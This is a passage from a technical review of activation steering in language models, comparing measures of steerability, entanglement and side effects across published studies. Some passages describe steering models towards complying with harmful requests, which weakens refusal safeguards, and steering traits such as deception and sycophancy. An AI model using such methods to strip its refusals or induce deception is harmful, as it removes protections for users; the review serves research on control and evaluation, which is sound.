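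Li and colleagues work out the case of 12 features in 4 dimensions, the size of a toy transformer they trained. The squared overlaps sum to at least 144/4 = 36. Subtracting 12 for the features' overlaps with themselves leaves at least 24, an average of 0.18 over the 132 remaining ordered pairs. The largest overlap must therefore be at least the square root of this, about 0.43. The same formula gives 0.5 for three features in two dimensions, which matches the three arrows 120 degrees apart. The bound isn't always attainable, because reaching it requires all the features to make equal angles with one another. Four-dimensional space has room for at most six such lines, so the true minimum for 12 features is somewhat above 0.43.

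The bound hardly constrains a real model, because it never exceeds 1/√M, however large N becomes. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, 1/√M is 1/64, or about 0.016.

Entanglement is hard to measure in a real model because its definition refers to every other feature, and nobody has a complete list. Li and colleagues acknowledge that N is difficult to estimate outside controlled settings, and for their one-billion-parameter models they reported the accuracy of toxicity probes rather than entanglement. A researcher can compute the largest cosine over a chosen list of features, but adding features can raise this value but never lower it, so comparing two models requires the same list for both. The directions also depend on the extraction method. Braun built steering vectors from seven styles of prompt and found that they pointed in distinct directions for the same behaviour, although they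 steered about equally well. Two researchers could therefore report different entanglement for the same behaviour in the same model.

### Steerability and the inputs that move the wrong way

Steerability is the slope of the preference m against the multiplier λ. With m̄(λ) for the average preference over the test questions, and a bar for an average over the multipliers tried, the least-squares slope is

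S = Σ (λₖ − λ̄)(m̄(λₖ) − m̄̄) / Σ (λₖ − λ̄)²

Braun uses seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. Their mean is zero and their squares sum to 7, so the formula reduces to S = Σ λₖ m̄(λₖ) / 7.

A slope summarises a curve well only if the curve is nearly straight. Suppose that adding a toxicity vector raises the preference for toxic answers by 2 for each unit of λ, but subtracting it changes nothing. Braun's formula then gives a steerability of 1, which looks fairly good, even though the vector would not help a developer reduce toxicity.

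Studies also measure the preference on different scales. Bhattarai and Alhanai and Braun use the difference between the raw scores (logits) of the two answers. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, converts the scores into the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, considering only the two options. Raising the logit difference by one increases this probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if the two scores start equal, but only from 0.982 to 0.993 if that answer already leads by four logits. A behaviour can therefore look easy to steer on one scale and nearly fixed on the other. The probability is closer to what a user would notice, while the logit difference shows changes that have not yet affected the choice.

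Raj also deals with the problem that a longer vector gives a steeper slope. He rescales all the behaviour vectors at a layer to the same length and reports the strength of a push relative to the typical length of the residual stream there:

η = ‖push‖ / average ‖x‖

With this measure one can ask whether two behaviours respond differently to pushes of the same relative size.

Averages also hide individual failures. If steering moves 80 per cent of inputs by 2 logits in the intended direction and the other 20 per cent by 3 logits the wrong way, the average effect is still 1 logit in the intended direction. Braun therefore reports the share of inputs that move the wrong way, P(Δm < 0), where Δm is the change in an input's preference from adding the vector. This share is best read alongside the average effect, because it counts a tiny shift the wrong way the same as a large one, and a vector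 with no systematic effect would score about 50 per cent rather than zero.

Most of these measures rest on multiple-choice questions, and Raj found that the results carry over unevenly to free text. He gave the steered models 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour and had a language model score each reply from 0 to 4. The scoring model was not told which model or setting had produced the reply. Average sycophancy scores moved as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when he steered against it and 2.77 when he steered towards it. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 when he steered against it, but it also fell slightly, to 2.51, when he steered towards it. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way he steered, so a developer who relied on the multiple-choice slope could make hallucination worse. The set of prompts is small, and nobody checked the scores against human ratings.

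### Why a reduction needs a price

A strong enough intervention can suppress any behaviour by damaging the model so badly that it produces gibberish, which is rarely toxic. Li and colleagues therefore report toxicity together with the model's cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text, where a higher loss means worse prediction. They used two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and steered the model by shifting the outputs of 30 attention heads, which are components inside the layers, at three strengths.

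| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

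At the strong setting, the model trained on toxic data looks far more controllable than the clean model, with a ToxiGen score of 2.6 against 19.8. But its loss has risen by 0.61, which raises its perplexity by more than 80 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for the clean model. It is fairer to compare its medium setting with the clean model's strong setting, because their losses are close (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, it still does much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but no better on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). At the weak settings, where loss rises very little for either model, it does better on both sets. So whether training on toxic data improved control at a given loss depends on the loss and on the prompts.

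One can avoid choosing the cost after seeing the results by fixing it in advance, which is the idea behind Raj's study. He tested steering with differences of means in four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, for seven behaviours that include sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. The procedure has four steps:

1. Build the steering vectors from one part of the data.
2. Choose the layer for each behaviour on a second part, looking only at how much the behaviour moves in the two directions.
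3. At that layer, choose the multiplier with the largest effect among those that keep the loss of capability within a limit ε.
4. Freeze the choice and test it on new questions, for both behaviour and capability.

Capability here means accuracy on three standard benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). A multiplier passes only if

min over benchmarks of (lower 95% confidence bound on the change in accuracy) ≥ −ε

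Raj set ε at 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. A multiplier of zero always passes, so the best option under this procedure can be to leave the model unchanged.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 cases. With the 1-point limit, the procedure applied no steering in 32 of them. Of the other 24, the effect on behaviour persisted on new questions in 23, but only 9 also stayed within the limit on the new capability questions. With the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 steered cases passed both tests, and with the 5-point limit 43 of 56 did. The average change in the behaviour's probability was almost the same on the selection data (0.125) and the test data (0.124).

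The poor result at the 1-point limit may be due more to the test's imprecision than to steering, as Raj acknowledges. If a harmless intervention corrected the model's answers to 2.5 per cent of 1,500 questions and made its answers to another 2.5 per cent wrong, the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy would still be about one percentage point below zero. Enforcing a limit this tight would take several times as many questions.

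A limit also protects only the tasks it covers. Raj took the settings he had chosen under the 3-point limit and tested them on two tasks outside the protected set. Perplexity on encyclopaedia text rose by 6.6 per cent on average. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10 points on average, although he used only 64 problems and the confidence interval excluded zero in just 14 of the 56 cases. Stronger pushes were associated with larger losses on both tasks.

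Raj also compared the vectors with a counterpart of the control task. He swapped the two answers at random in about half of the training pairs, averaged the differences as before and steered with the resulting shuffled vectors. These had almost no effect on average, but they varied so much that the real vector had an effect above the top of their range in only 72.5 per cent of settings, and in 53 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B alone. This is probably because a shuffled vector is still an average of differences between answers, and may by chance point partly along the behaviour's direction. Comparing the real vectors only with random directions, which is easier, would have made them look more specific to the behaviour.

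### Whether cosine predicts side effects

If entanglement matters for control, steering one behaviour should disturb another more when their directions overlap more. Raj tested this on all 42 ordered pairs of his seven behaviours, at seven depths in each of the four models, for a total of 1,176 measurements. Each steering vector he added was 0.2 times the typical length of the residual stream. For each pair, he compared the cosine between the two behaviours' vectors with the change in the second behaviour when he steered the first.

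With signs included, the rank correlation between overlap and side effect was 0.290. Behaviours with similar directions tended to rise together, and when two behaviours had opposed directions, one tended to fall as the other rose, though there were many exceptions. With signs removed, the correlation between the size of the overlap and the size of the side effect was 0.042, which is indistinguishable from zero.

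This makes entanglement an awkward measure, because it is an absolute cosine. A push along A moves the activation by a known amount along the neighbour's direction, but the neighbouring behaviour changes according to g · push, where g is now that behaviour's response to small changes in the activation. The prediction can fail because the cosine predicts the side effect only if g points along the neighbour's direction, which is not guaranteed.

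Raj's result doesn't rule out a connection. At six of the seven depths, the average side effect was only 0.006 to 0.016 in probability, so there was little to predict. At the other depth, a bit less than halfway through the models, it reached 0.036. The result also covers only seven related behaviours, a small sample of what a model represents, and Li and colleagues' hypothesis is about damage to general abilities rather than to other behaviours. A study that uses entanglement as its measure of R should probably also measure the side effects rather than infer them from the cosine.

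### Side effects across behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured the side effects of steering in *SteeringControl*, a benchmark of 17 datasets that they later renamed SteeringSafety. They steered harmful generation, hallucination and demographic bias, and measured changes in other behaviours such as sycophancy, political views and reasoning. The main results cover five steering methods in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For harmful generation, they steered the models towards complying with harmful requests, so success means that the safeguard was easy to break.

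They score a method's effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that it achieves. If y is the score before steering, on a scale where 1 is perfect,

effectiveness = (y(steered) − y) / (1 − y)

averaged over the behaviours that they steered. This handles different starting levels better than a plain difference does, since going from 0.6 to 0.8 and from 0.90 to 0.95 both count as half of the way. It becomes erratic near the top, where a slip from 0.98 to 0.96 counts as −1. They call the shift in the behaviours that they did not steer "entanglement" as well, but they compute it from the model's answers and not from cosines.

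Side effects were largest for social behaviours, such as sycophancy and describing oneself as human, and for moral and political judgements, while reasoning was little affected. Some effects would have been hard to predict. Steering against hallucination shifted political views in opposite directions in different models. Of two methods for reducing made-up facts in Llama 3.1 8B, one reduced a closely related failure, contradicting the text supplied in the prompt, and the other made it worse. Side effects therefore depend on the combination of model, behaviour and method, which makes it difficult to attribute them to the model's representation alone.

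Siu and colleagues also rank the methods by dividing effectiveness by side effects. This ratio can mislead because a very small side effect can produce a high score even when the benefit is small. One method scored above 7 for bias in two models although it barely reduced the bias. Fixing the permitted side effect in advance, as Raj does for capability, avoids this problem.

By default, they discarded any steering direction that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this check, steering was at least as effective for harmful generation and hallucination, but side effects rose sharply, often more than doubling. They then tried conditional steering, which applies the direction only when the activations resemble those of the prompts it is meant for. For harmful generation, this kept the full effect and brought side effects back to near their level with the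 check. It worked poorly for bias, probably because questions about bias look much like ordinary ones. The same direction in the same model can therefore have quite different side effects depending on when the developer applies it.

### The effort that a set reduction needs

None of the steering measures applies to a developer who relies on prompts or further training. For these methods the natural measure is the effort needed to reach a set level of the behaviour. With preference optimisation it could be

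n(r, ε) = the fewest preference pairs that bring the behaviour down to level r on new prompts, with a loss of capability of at most ε

A researcher would train copies of each model on, say, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pairs and find how many pairs each model needs to reach r. For prompting, the researcher could count how many example replies the prompt must contain.

Li and colleagues instead held the effort fixed and compared the toxicity that remained. After DPO, the model with 10 per cent toxic data was less toxic than the clean model. It may have fallen below the clean model's final toxicity after a small fraction of the training pairs or only near the end, and a developer would need very different budgets in the two cases.

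The measure depends on the quality of the pairs, so every model needs the same pool. Some models may never reach r, and their result should be reported as "more than 2,000" rather than as an exact number. The level r should be a final level, not a percentage drop, because the models start from different base rates.

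## Comparing behaviours: does a clearer representation go with easier steering?

The predictive claim is easiest to test across behaviours. A researcher can build steering vectors for dozens of behaviours in one model, then check whether the clearly represented behaviours are the easiest to steer. In most such studies they are, at least on multiple-choice questions. It is less certain that the model's representation makes them easier to steer. The models tested have at most 14 billion parameters, and nearly all the experiments use difference-of-means steering.

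### Some behaviours barely respond

According to Braun's summary, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat and found that the effect varied greatly between behaviours and between inputs for the same behaviour. Many inputs were "anti-steerable", meaning that adding the vector made the intended answer less likely. This was partly because the models favoured particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even when the training data were balanced. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other.

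Braun ran a similar test on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 datasets. One of them measures short-sightedness, for example by offering the model a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. Braun built each steering vector from 250 questions and tested it on another 500. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs. Across datasets, this share ranged from 3 per cent to 50 per cent, which is no better than chance.

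### Agreement between the training examples

Two properties of the training activations predicted these differences: mean alignment (how closely the individual activation differences align with the steering vector) and the discriminability index d'. In Braun's data, both had statistically significant rank correlations with steerability, the average effect per input, and the share of inputs that moved the wrong way.

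The correlation with the wrong-way share is the most informative of these, because the other two outcomes depend on the length of the steering vector, and so does mean alignment. Mean alignment is an average of cosines, so it appears to ignore length. But suppose that the individual differences Δᵢ all have the same length L. Their average is the steering vector μ, so

mean alignment = (1/n) Σ (μ · Δᵢ) / (‖μ‖ L) = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖ L) = ‖μ‖ / L

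Individual differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which lowers the alignment and shortens the steering vector by the same factor. Braun found that the individual differences had broadly similar lengths across datasets. They were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable ones. A multiplier of 1 therefore pushed the model roughly twice as hard for the most steerable behaviours as for the least steerable ones. Mean alignment is therefore affected by the same circularity as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The wrong-way share largely avoids this problem, because doubling a small push doubles its effect on each input without changing the sign.

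For the least steerable datasets, the two groups of activations overlapped heavily along the steering vector (low d'), but linear discriminant analysis found directions that separated them completely. This might suggest that the model represents these behaviours clearly along some other direction, but the evidence is weak because Braun fitted the directions to 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions and measured separation on the same activations.

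Braun also varied the prompts used to build the vectors, for example by putting an instruction or five worked examples before each question. This made the training examples agree much more closely with each other. With some of these prompts, a vector built from only ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector built from all the pairs, for most datasets. But steering became no more reliable, and 29 to 43 per cent of inputs still moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt style. This is probably because an instruction repeated before every question shifts all the activations in the same way, whether or not the shift has much to do with the behaviour. Mean alignment can therefore be compared between behaviours only if the prompt style is the same. Braun tested every vector on questions in the original format, which may have put the other styles at a disadvantage.

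Steering vectors built from different prompt styles had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets. For many pairs of styles, steering effects correlated above 0.8 across datasets. Braun concludes that unreliable steering comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training prompts probably can't fix it. The test questions could also be responsible, because every vector was tested on the same ones. If the model's answers to some questions come mostly from a bias towards "A" or "Yes", those answers will be hard to change with any vector.

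### Six models and 38 datasets

Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the comparison to three families of chat models. They used 38 datasets, of which 26 cover personality and attitudes, five cover truthfulness and seven cover safety. The table gives the correlation between SNR and steerability across all dataset-layer pairs.

| Model | Correlation (Pearson) | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, layer averages removed | Rank correlation, dataset averages removed |
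|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The column with layer averages removed is the one that compares behaviours. Its values are at least as high as the plain rank correlations, so depth does not explain the relation. In every model they are also higher than the values with dataset averages removed. Pooled over the models, the ordinary correlation was 0.74 whichever averages were removed.

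The relation also holds within each group of datasets. The ordinary correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.81 for the personality datasets, from 0.69 to 0.86 for truthfulness and from 0.77 to 0.90 for safety. The relation therefore doesn't arise just because, say, safety questions are both easier to separate and easier to steer than personality questions.

Two more elaborate measures did worse. Manifold capacity, which depends on how few random dimensions are enough to keep the two groups apart, had correlations between 0.47 and 0.76. Intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent ways the activation differences vary, had correlations between 0.16 and 0.39. A higher intrinsic dimension went with better steering for safety and truthfulness, but with worse steering for personality. A study that used only one of these groups could have reported its result as a general finding.

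Bhattarai and Alhanai checked whether the SNR predicted steerability only because it includes the length of the steering vector. For the personality datasets, they correlated each of the two parts of the SNR with steerability separately. The full ratio was generally the better predictor, with Qwen 3 4B as the only exception. This suggests that the spread of the activations adds some information, but the ratio still contains the squared length of the vector, so steering with vectors of equal length would be a cleaner test.

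The correlations are also less precise than they look. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so 38 datasets yield 1,216 points, but the layers of one dataset share the same questions and have similar activations, so these points are not independent. For Qwen 3 14B, Bhattarai and Alhanai give a 95 per cent interval of 0.72 to 0.82 around the correlation of 0.77. With only 38 independent points, the usual formula gives about 0.60 to 0.87. The relation is still clearly positive, but most of the differences between models in the table could be due to chance.

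### What a high signal-to-noise ratio detects

Bhattarai and Alhanai ran their simulation to find out why the SNR predicts steerability. The procedure was as follows:

1. Create a set of feature directions in a space of 512 to 5,120 dimensions, and limit the overlap between any two to a maximum that ranges from 0.04 to 0.24.
2. Choose one direction, v₀, as the behaviour.
3. Generate 400 pairs of activations. In each activation, 20 to 120 other features are active at random strengths. The two groups differ only in the average strength of v₀.
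4. Compute the steering vector μ as a difference of means, and measure its cosine with v₀.

Across 6,000 runs, the SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this cosine. Its correlation with the number of active features was −0.33, and its correlation with the maximum overlap was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero.

The correlation of 0.91 is close to a mathematical necessity. Let δ be the true distance between the groups along v₀, S the total spread in the denominator of the SNR, and n the number of pairs. If the other features vary independently in the two groups, random error adds about S/n to the squared length of μ. Then

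SNR ≈ (δ² + S/n) / S

cosine² ≈ δ² / (δ² + S/n) = 1 − 1/(n · SNR)

With n fixed at 400, the cosine depends only on the SNR. An SNR of 0.003 gives a cosine of about 0.41, and an SNR of 0.01 gives 0.87. Overlap hardly matters because the other features have the same average strength in both groups, so subtracting one group's mean from the other's cancels them.

In real datasets, the two groups of answers can differ in more than the intended behaviour. If the abusive answers in a toxicity dataset are also angrier than the civil ones, the difference of means contains both toxicity and anger. Suppose that anger shifts the activations as far as toxicity does, in a perpendicular direction. The squared distance between the groups doubles, so the SNR roughly doubles too, but the cosine between μ and the toxicity direction is at most 0.71. A high SNR in real data therefore indicates that the average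 difference is large compared with the noise, but not that it captures the intended behaviour.

If steering works badly only because the researcher has estimated the behaviour's direction poorly, more or better examples can improve it without changing the model. Random error in the estimate is probably not the main problem in Braun's experiments, because for most datasets the vectors had almost stopped changing by 150 pairs, yet the success of steering still varied widely. The two remaining explanations are that the model may have no single direction for some behaviours, or that some datasets may mix several behaviours together, and the correlations can't distinguish between them.

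### A null result from free-form answers

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relation. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, formatting habits, stock characters such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. The model wrote free-form answers, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. The correlation between the separation of the training examples and the average score was −0.045. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which excludes a relation as strong as those in multiple-choice tests.

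Bas and Novak's study differs from the others in ways that could hide a relation between clearer representation and easier steering. They describe their separation measure inconsistently, first as a difference between activations and later as a difference between the trait scores of the training examples. The second would not measure the representation. They also measure success by the score under steering, not by the change from the unsteered model, so a behaviour the model already shows would count as a success even if steering did nothing.

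Strong steering also complicates the comparison. The trait score rose with the steering coefficient up to a point, then fell as the text broke down. Averaged over all trials, relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. A longer vector makes the text break down at a smaller coefficient, so good separation could lower the average score even for a behaviour that responds well to weak steering. This is mostly not a problem in studies that fit a slope to the scores of two answer letters, because the model never has to write a coherent reply.

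The type of behaviour made a large difference. The averages for steering and for prompting the same model were:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering shifts dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This fits the distinction between propensity and knowledge, although they steered at only one layer, and another might work better for public figures. The table also shows that steerability can be a poor guide to controllability, since imitating Marie Curie is hard to bring about with a steering vector but easy with a prompt. All these scores measure how well a behaviour can be brought out, whereas a developer who wants to restrict a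 behaviour has to suppress it.

### Closeness to the model's output

A direction that separates two groups perfectly will still have no effect if later layers do not use it. A better predictor of steering success might therefore be how close a representation is to the model's output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measures this with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The paper's measure, linear accessibility, is the share of prompts for which the correct next word then has the highest probability.

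Billa built 25 sets of prompts in a consistent format. Each set had two possible one-word answers, with about the same number of prompts for each. The steering vector for a set was the difference between the mean activations for the two answers, and Billa measured success by how much steering raised the probability of the target word. Across 24 of these sets, the highest accessibility at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. Naming the continent was among the most accessible concepts, with a peak of 0.70, and steering in Llama 3.1 8B raised the probability of the target word by 0.77. For concepts related to whether a number is odd or even, accessibility typically peaked below 0.05 and steering changed the probability by less than 0.01.

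Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. It was even lower, at 0.18 and not significant, when Billa compared sets that differed in prompt format and number of possible answers. Such differences could also have obscured a relation in the study by Bas and Novak, which covers behaviours ranging from double spacing to psychopathy.

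A trained linear probe's accuracy did not predict which layers could be steered. The probe classified more than 93 per cent of cases correctly at every layer, but steering at the early layers did nothing. Billa describes concepts that are present but not yet accessible as nonlinearly encoded, and argues that they need nonlinear methods. This is doubtful, because a linear probe could read the concept. The experiments show that one linear method, the difference of means, failed at the early layers. Other linear interventions might work, but Billa did not test the alternatives.

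Most of the concepts are facts or word relations with a single correct next word. Accessibility and success both depend on that word's probability, so some correlation is expected. Sycophancy and deception have no single answer word, so applying the measure to them would require a different definition of accessibility. Billa did steer refusal in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Steering at the middle layer, which had no effect on facts in Gemma 2 2B, worked well for refusal, and the two groups of prompts were almost perfectly separable at that layer.

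### Crowded features need a smaller push

None of these measures captures entanglement. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few active at a time. Each feature has its own direction, so a researcher can steer with it without computing a difference of means.

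Khan and colleagues selected features that were more active on harmful requests than on neutral text and that affected the model's output. They measured how crowded each feature was by its highest cosine similarity with any other feature and its average cosine similarity with its 50 nearest neighbours. They then added each feature at increasing strengths and recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by ten percentage points.

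Features with close neighbours were easier to steer, in that they needed smaller coefficients, although entanglement might be expected to make steering harder. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation with the required coefficient was −0.49 for the highest cosine and −0.55 for the average cosine. A simple explanation is that adding a feature also pushes the model along its neighbours, which can raise refusal too. Suppose that one unit of a feature raises refusal by 1 point directly. If it has five neighbours at a cosine of 0.4, and each raises refusal by 0.5 points per unit, they add another 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1 point, so the feature needs only half the coefficient. In line with this, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as well aligned with an average refusal direction as those of features that were hard to steer.

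The result is compatible with the near-zero correlation between SNR and overlap that Bhattarai and Alhanai found in their simulation. The simulation included no model output or steering, so it showed only that SNR doesn't predict overlap. Overlap could still affect how a behaviour responds to steering. The result also doesn't refute the hypothesis of Li and colleagues that entangled features are harder to control, because their concern is damage to other abilities. Steering a crowded feature could take a smaller push and still do more damage if some of its neighbours have nothing to do with refusal. Khan and colleagues leave side effects to future work.

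The relation is also fairly unstable. It disappeared in the last layers of Gemma 2 2B, and in Llama 3.1 8B the correlations were only −0.16 to −0.27. In Qwen 3 8B, the correlation across all 113 features was about 0.28 in the opposite direction, but it vanished among the 98 features that reached the threshold. Even in the Gemma models, crowding helped to rank the features but hardly predicted the size of the coefficient. The measurements were coarse, since Khan and colleagues tried only eight positive coefficients and detected refusals with a list of key phrases, which missed more than 40 per cent of the refusals. They steered only towards more refusal, so it remains open whether crowded features are easier to suppress.

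### The same concepts respond in different models

Comparing behaviours can guide the choice of training data only if the differences in how clearly they are represented come from the models, but there are signs that these differences come mostly from the behaviours themselves.

Tan and colleagues found that steerability correlated strongly between two models from different developers. Billa similarly found that accessibility in Gemma 2 2B predicted steering effects in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. These figures are nearly as high as when accessibility and steering are measured in the same model. A developer can therefore screen concepts in a small model to find out which are likely to respond to steering in a larger one. But this also means that the particular state of the larger model's representation adds little to the prediction.

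Models trained on similar text may learn similar representations, and those representations may make a concept easy or hard to steer. But a common one-word answer could also make a concept both accessible and steerable in every model.

Existing data could narrow this down. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured SNR and steerability for the same 38 datasets in six models. One could rank the datasets within each model on both measures, which avoids comparing raw values between models of different widths, and then subtract each dataset's average rank across the six models. The remaining variation would show whether a behaviour that one model separates unusually well, compared with the other models, is also unusually easy to steer in that model. Their published control for datasets can't show this, because they applied it within each model. The models also differ in size, architecture and post-training,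 so even a positive result would show only a correlation.

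## Checking whether the direction that detects a behaviour also controls it

Even if clearly represented behaviours tend to be easier to steer, the direction that detects a particular behaviour may not control it. To find out, a researcher has to find a direction that detects one behaviour in one model, push the activations along it and see whether the behaviour changes. There is a detection-control gap if the direction detects the behaviour but pushing along it doesn't change the behaviour.

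Researchers found a similar gap between locating a fact in a model and editing it. Meng and colleagues (2022) traced facts to particular parts of a model and edited them there, which suggested that finding a fact shows where to change it. But Hase and colleagues (2023) found that locating facts does not predict whether edits succeed. Liu (2026) cites this result in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*.

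### The checks, in order

A full test has five steps:

1. Find a direction that detects the behaviour, and test it on held-out examples against a classifier that always gives the commoner answer.
2. Add the direction to the activations at several strengths and with both signs, and measure the behaviour.
3. Repeat this with random directions of the same length at the same layer.
4. Use the same code on a behaviour known to respond, such as refusal, and check that the measurement can register a change of the expected size.
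5. If nothing happens, try other layers, several layers at once, and several directions at once.

Almost any strong push changes the output somehow, so the sign of the change matters. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) steered Gemma 3 4B along a direction that separates settled gains and losses from those still on paper, and asked the model how much it would bet next. At one strength, the average bet rose by 7 Swiss francs when they pushed towards "settled" and by 12 when they pushed towards "on paper". If the direction controlled the bet, one of these pushes would have lowered it.

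The number of random directions limits how small a p-value the third step can produce. If the real direction has no special effect, the chance that it beats all N random ones is 1/(N + 1). *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026), a study of empathy, used 12 random directions of matched length, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/13, or 0.077. Reaching 0.05 would have taken 19 random directions.

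Without the fourth step, a null result could come from broken code or an insensitive measure. Liu used the same code to steer refusal and succeeded (p = 0.008). Jisun also tested the measure by giving an automated empathy classifier 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how well they showed understanding of the other person's situation. The classifier couldn't reliably tell the replies in each pair apart. It also detected no change when Jisun steered towards this kind of understanding, but it could have missed a real effect.

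### Code fences and invented places

Galeone and colleagues carried out most of these checks in an unreviewed preprint from June 2026, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. In their positive case, a single vector from the output weights both detects and controls code fencing, the use of marks called fences to display text as code. Each row of these weights is a direction that makes one token more likely, and the vector is the row for an opening brace minus the row for the fence. Adding this vector at layers 20 to 25 removed the fences on every test query, and the answers stayed correct. The added vector was only 0.6 per cent as long as the activations, and none of 100 random directions affected fencing.

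The result was different for invented entities. Galeone and colleagues built two detectors for them. One was a difference of means between questions about invented and real entities. The other was the average output-weight row for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" minus the average row for confident ones such as "The". Both separated invented from real entities almost perfectly. To get a direction that produces refusal, they subtracted the output weights for words such as "Yes" from those for words such as "cannot".

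The output-weight detector had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction, an angle of about 83 degrees. The difference of means had a cosine of −0.06 with it. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

Pushing activations along the difference of means, the more natural of the two detectors, made the model refuse less and fabricate more. Pushing them along the output-weight detector cut fabrication from about 70 to 40 per cent without causing refusals of questions about real entities. This detector controlled part of the behaviour even though it is 83 degrees from the refusal direction. This is less surprising given that adding the detector in the last layers directly raises the probability that the model opens with "Unfortunately".

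The cosine of 0.12 may also say little about the model. The word lists behind the two directions overlap. Both directions favour "I" and oppose "The", while "It" is favoured by the detector and opposed by the refusal direction. The detector uses two lists of five words and the refusal direction two lists of four. If the rows for different words were equally long and at right angles to each other, the shared words alone would give

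cosine = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√0.4 × √0.5) ≈ 0.11

Galeone and colleagues found cosines between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. They argue that word choice can't explain this agreement because the models have different vocabularies. But they used the same lists in every model, so the overlap could produce much of the agreement.

They then tried a compromise between detecting and refusing, by rotating the detector towards the refusal direction:

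d(θ) = cos θ · (detector) + sin θ · (part of the refusal direction at right angles to the detector)

Rotating the detector direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raises the cosine between them from 0.12 to about 0.37. The new direction gives the detector a weight of 0.97 and refusal a weight of 0.26. On new questions, it raised refusals from 40 to 73 per cent for obviously invented names, and from 13 to 60 per cent for plausible ones such as the "Treaty of Valmora". It caused one false refusal in 55 questions about real entities.

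The rotation may have had little to do with this improvement. Galeone and colleagues give no results for the unrotated detector on these questions. In the small trial they used to choose the angle, the unrotated detector produced refusals for 17 of 20 invented entities and the rotated one for 18. All angles up to 90 degrees gave between 16 and 18 refusals.

Steering causes few false refusals, even though it adds the same vector whatever the question and so can't by itself separate invented entities from real ones. If it makes the model refuse questions about invented entities but not real ones, the model must already have been closer to refusing the invented ones. Recognizing unfamiliar names therefore seems to influence whether the model refuses, though often too weakly to cause a refusal without steering. This fits poorly with Galeone and colleagues' conclusion that detecting and acting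 are independent.

It would be convenient if the angle between the two directions predicted whether a behaviour can be steered. Galeone and colleagues reject this reading of their own measure:

- Even code fencing, which is easy to steer, has a wide angle when the detector comes from activations.
- There is no single detecting direction to measure from. Their two detectors for invented entities both worked almost perfectly, yet had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other.
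- The two behaviours differed in whether the direction that steers also detects. For fencing it did so almost perfectly, whereas the refusal direction separated invented from real entities with an AUC of only about 0.7.

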